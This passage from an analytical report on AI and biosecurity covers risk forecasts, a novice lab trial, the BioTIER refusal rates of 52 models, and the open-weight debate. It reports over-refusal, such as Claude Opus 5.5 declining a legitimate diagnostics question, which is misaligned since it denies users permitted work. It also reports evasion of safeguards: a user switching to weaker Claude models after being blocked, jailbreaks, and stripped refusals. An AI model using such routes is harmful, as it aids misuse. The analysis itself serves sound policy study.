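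In the last row, the measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the AI ability adds, or about 90 per cent. This reduction can't be attributed to model safeguards alone, because the estimate also assumes that major economies make DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. Suppose that safeguards alone would leave 90 per cent of the added risk and screening alone would leave 12 per cent. If the two worked independently, about 11 per cent would remain, which matches the experts' medians. Swapping the two numbers gives the same result, so the combined estimate is compatible with safeguards accounting for most of the reduction or hardly any of it.

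The 0.4 per cent estimate also assumes that the most advanced models stay closed. Z.ai and Moonshot have since published the weights of models only months behind the best hosted ones, so the estimate applies to a stricter policy than the current one.

### A trial with 153 novices

The forecasts depend partly on whether AI can teach people to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the reconstruction of a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

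Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

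The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. It is better evidence against a very large benefit than against a modest one.

The participants' experience suggests why the models helped so little. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues think novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

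Real attackers would face obstacles that the trial left out. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, or already be a trained biologist. The trial can't show how much AI would help someone who knows how to work in a laboratory and lacks only some specialised knowledge.

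Later models may also help novices more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. It also cites evidence that current models can guide a user accurately through reconstructing a live virus. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert on its tests of biological knowledge.

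None of these results shows that a novice with a 2026 model would do better in a laboratory. Models already did very well on written tests in mid-2025, and Hong's participants still struggled. More accurate answers would remove one of their problems, but they would still need practice. Automated laboratories could reduce that need, which is why Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Repeating the trial with newer models would be the most direct test.

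### How the trial changed the forecasts

In a later Forecasting Research Institute survey about the same trial, 77 forecasters predicted the results in advance. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40 per cent.

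Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The question differed slightly from the one in the 2025 study, because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

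The forecasters also estimated the risk under different possible results of a future trial. If 25 per cent of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 per cent without it, the median risk would be 0.7 per cent. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3 per cent, close to the 2025 panel's estimate for a world in which half of non-experts could make influenza virus. But the forecasters expected much lower success rates, with median predictions for the AI group of 7 per cent in a 2026 trial and 11 per cent in a 2030 one.

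All these numbers should be treated cautiously. The 2025 panel expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, while the later panel expected far too much of AI in the laboratory. The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high.

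### Which models answer dangerous questions

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, compared how 52 models respond to biology questions. Their test, developed at SecureBio, includes 398 requests that a model should refuse from an ordinary user and 144 that it should answer. The researchers asked each question directly, without jailbreaks. These are the shares of dangerous requests that some of the models refused:

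| Model | Access | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hosted | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (July 2026) | Hosted | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | Hosted | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 47.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Hosted | 41.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 33.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Hosted | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open-weight | 5.6% |

The best hosted models refused far more than any open-weight model, but hosting didn't guarantee strong safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less often than the open-weight GLM-5.2. The bird-flu researcher in Anthropic's misuse report also used Sonnet 4 and another weaker Claude model after the stronger ones blocked the subject.

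Hosted safeguards can also change quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 45.5 per cent of the dangerous requests in May, before Google added filters to its API. Its refusal rate had risen by July, and the increase barely affected its answers to harmless questions. GPT-5.5's refusal rate, by contrast, fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent.

In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more readily than American models did, though public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, as in cybersecurity. SaferAI's result was more worrying because the model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web.

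These results probably differ because the tests used different requests. Marshall and colleagues included obviously dangerous requests, while a dual-use task can look like ordinary research. GLM-5.2's refusals in CAISI's cybersecurity tests also depended on how the request was worded. None of the three tests shows how the model behaves after someone removes its refusals.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that open-weight models generally lag closed ones by about four months. It argues that even the best hosted safeguards "offer little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous requests, so someone Claude refuses can ask another model.

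BioTIER and CAISI's biology test measure whether a model answers, not whether its answer is correct. A permissive model that gets important details wrong is a poor substitute for a more accurate one, especially for a novice who can't spot the errors. This is only partly reassuring, because open-weight models already do well on tests of practical knowledge. Zhang notes that in OpenAI's 2025 tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about laboratory know-how and troubleshooting experiments.

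Strict safeguards also obstruct legitimate biology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless questions, although most of its mistakes concerned topics close to dangerous ones. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (September 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds to answer a question about a method for analysing patient samples, while four open-weight models and the older Claude Opus 5 answered it. A molecular biologist scored the best open-weight answers at 85 per cent and Opus 5's answer at 75 per cent. This was one question with one judge, but it concerned the kind of work that helps doctors identify infections.

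Marshall and colleagues suggest a compromise similar to the access programmes in cybersecurity. Models would refuse the most dangerous questions from almost everyone, answer less dangerous dual-use questions for verified scientists, and answer ordinary biology questions for all users.

### Are model safeguards the main barrier?

The first reason for strong safeguards in biology is the possible harm. The experts estimated the risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. If their medians are right, lowering that risk from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent a year would prevent at least 850 deaths a year on average. Nobody can undo an epidemic the way a hospital can restore its computer systems from backups after a cyberattack. Other defences also take longer to build in biology, which makes delaying attackers' access more valuable, provided that governments use the time to build them.

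Some developers already consider the danger plausible enough to act on. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4.8 reflect evidence that it could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known types of weapon. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the think tank CSIS, goes further, describing models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices and American defences as ill-equipped.

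Sceptics reply that a lack of information rarely stops an attacker. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that much of the research was speculative or methodologically weak, and that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Its conclusion about capabilities is now two years old, but the Hong trial supports the broader point that knowing a procedure is different from being able to carry it out. Specialised AI tools for biological design raise a separate concern. In 2025, the National Academies found very little empirical research on their risks, and noted that designing an agent that spreads between people is harder than designing a toxic molecule.

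The sceptics' argument is strongest for novices. If someone can't keep cells alive, a correct answer from an AI model won't get them far, and a refusal prevents little. A trained biologist already has that skill and may gain more from the same answer. Publishing a model's weights probably adds the most risk in cybersecurity by helping less skilled people, whereas in biology the main concern may be people who have laboratory skills but would struggle to plan a whole project alone. No published laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps them.

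Governments can also control access to the materials and equipment an attacker needs. Suppliers can refuse suspicious DNA orders, and laboratories can restrict who uses their equipment, even when an attacker has an open-weight model whose refusals have been removed. These controls would matter even if AI safeguards were excellent, because some attackers won't need AI.

But they don't make every model safe to publish after a short delay. If worst-case tests before release suggested that a model could substantially help trained biologists cause an epidemic, four months of early access would give defenders time to update the screening software but not to develop and distribute a vaccine. The developer would have a stronger reason to filter the dangerous material out of the training data and retrain the model, or to keep the weights private until the other defences were in place.
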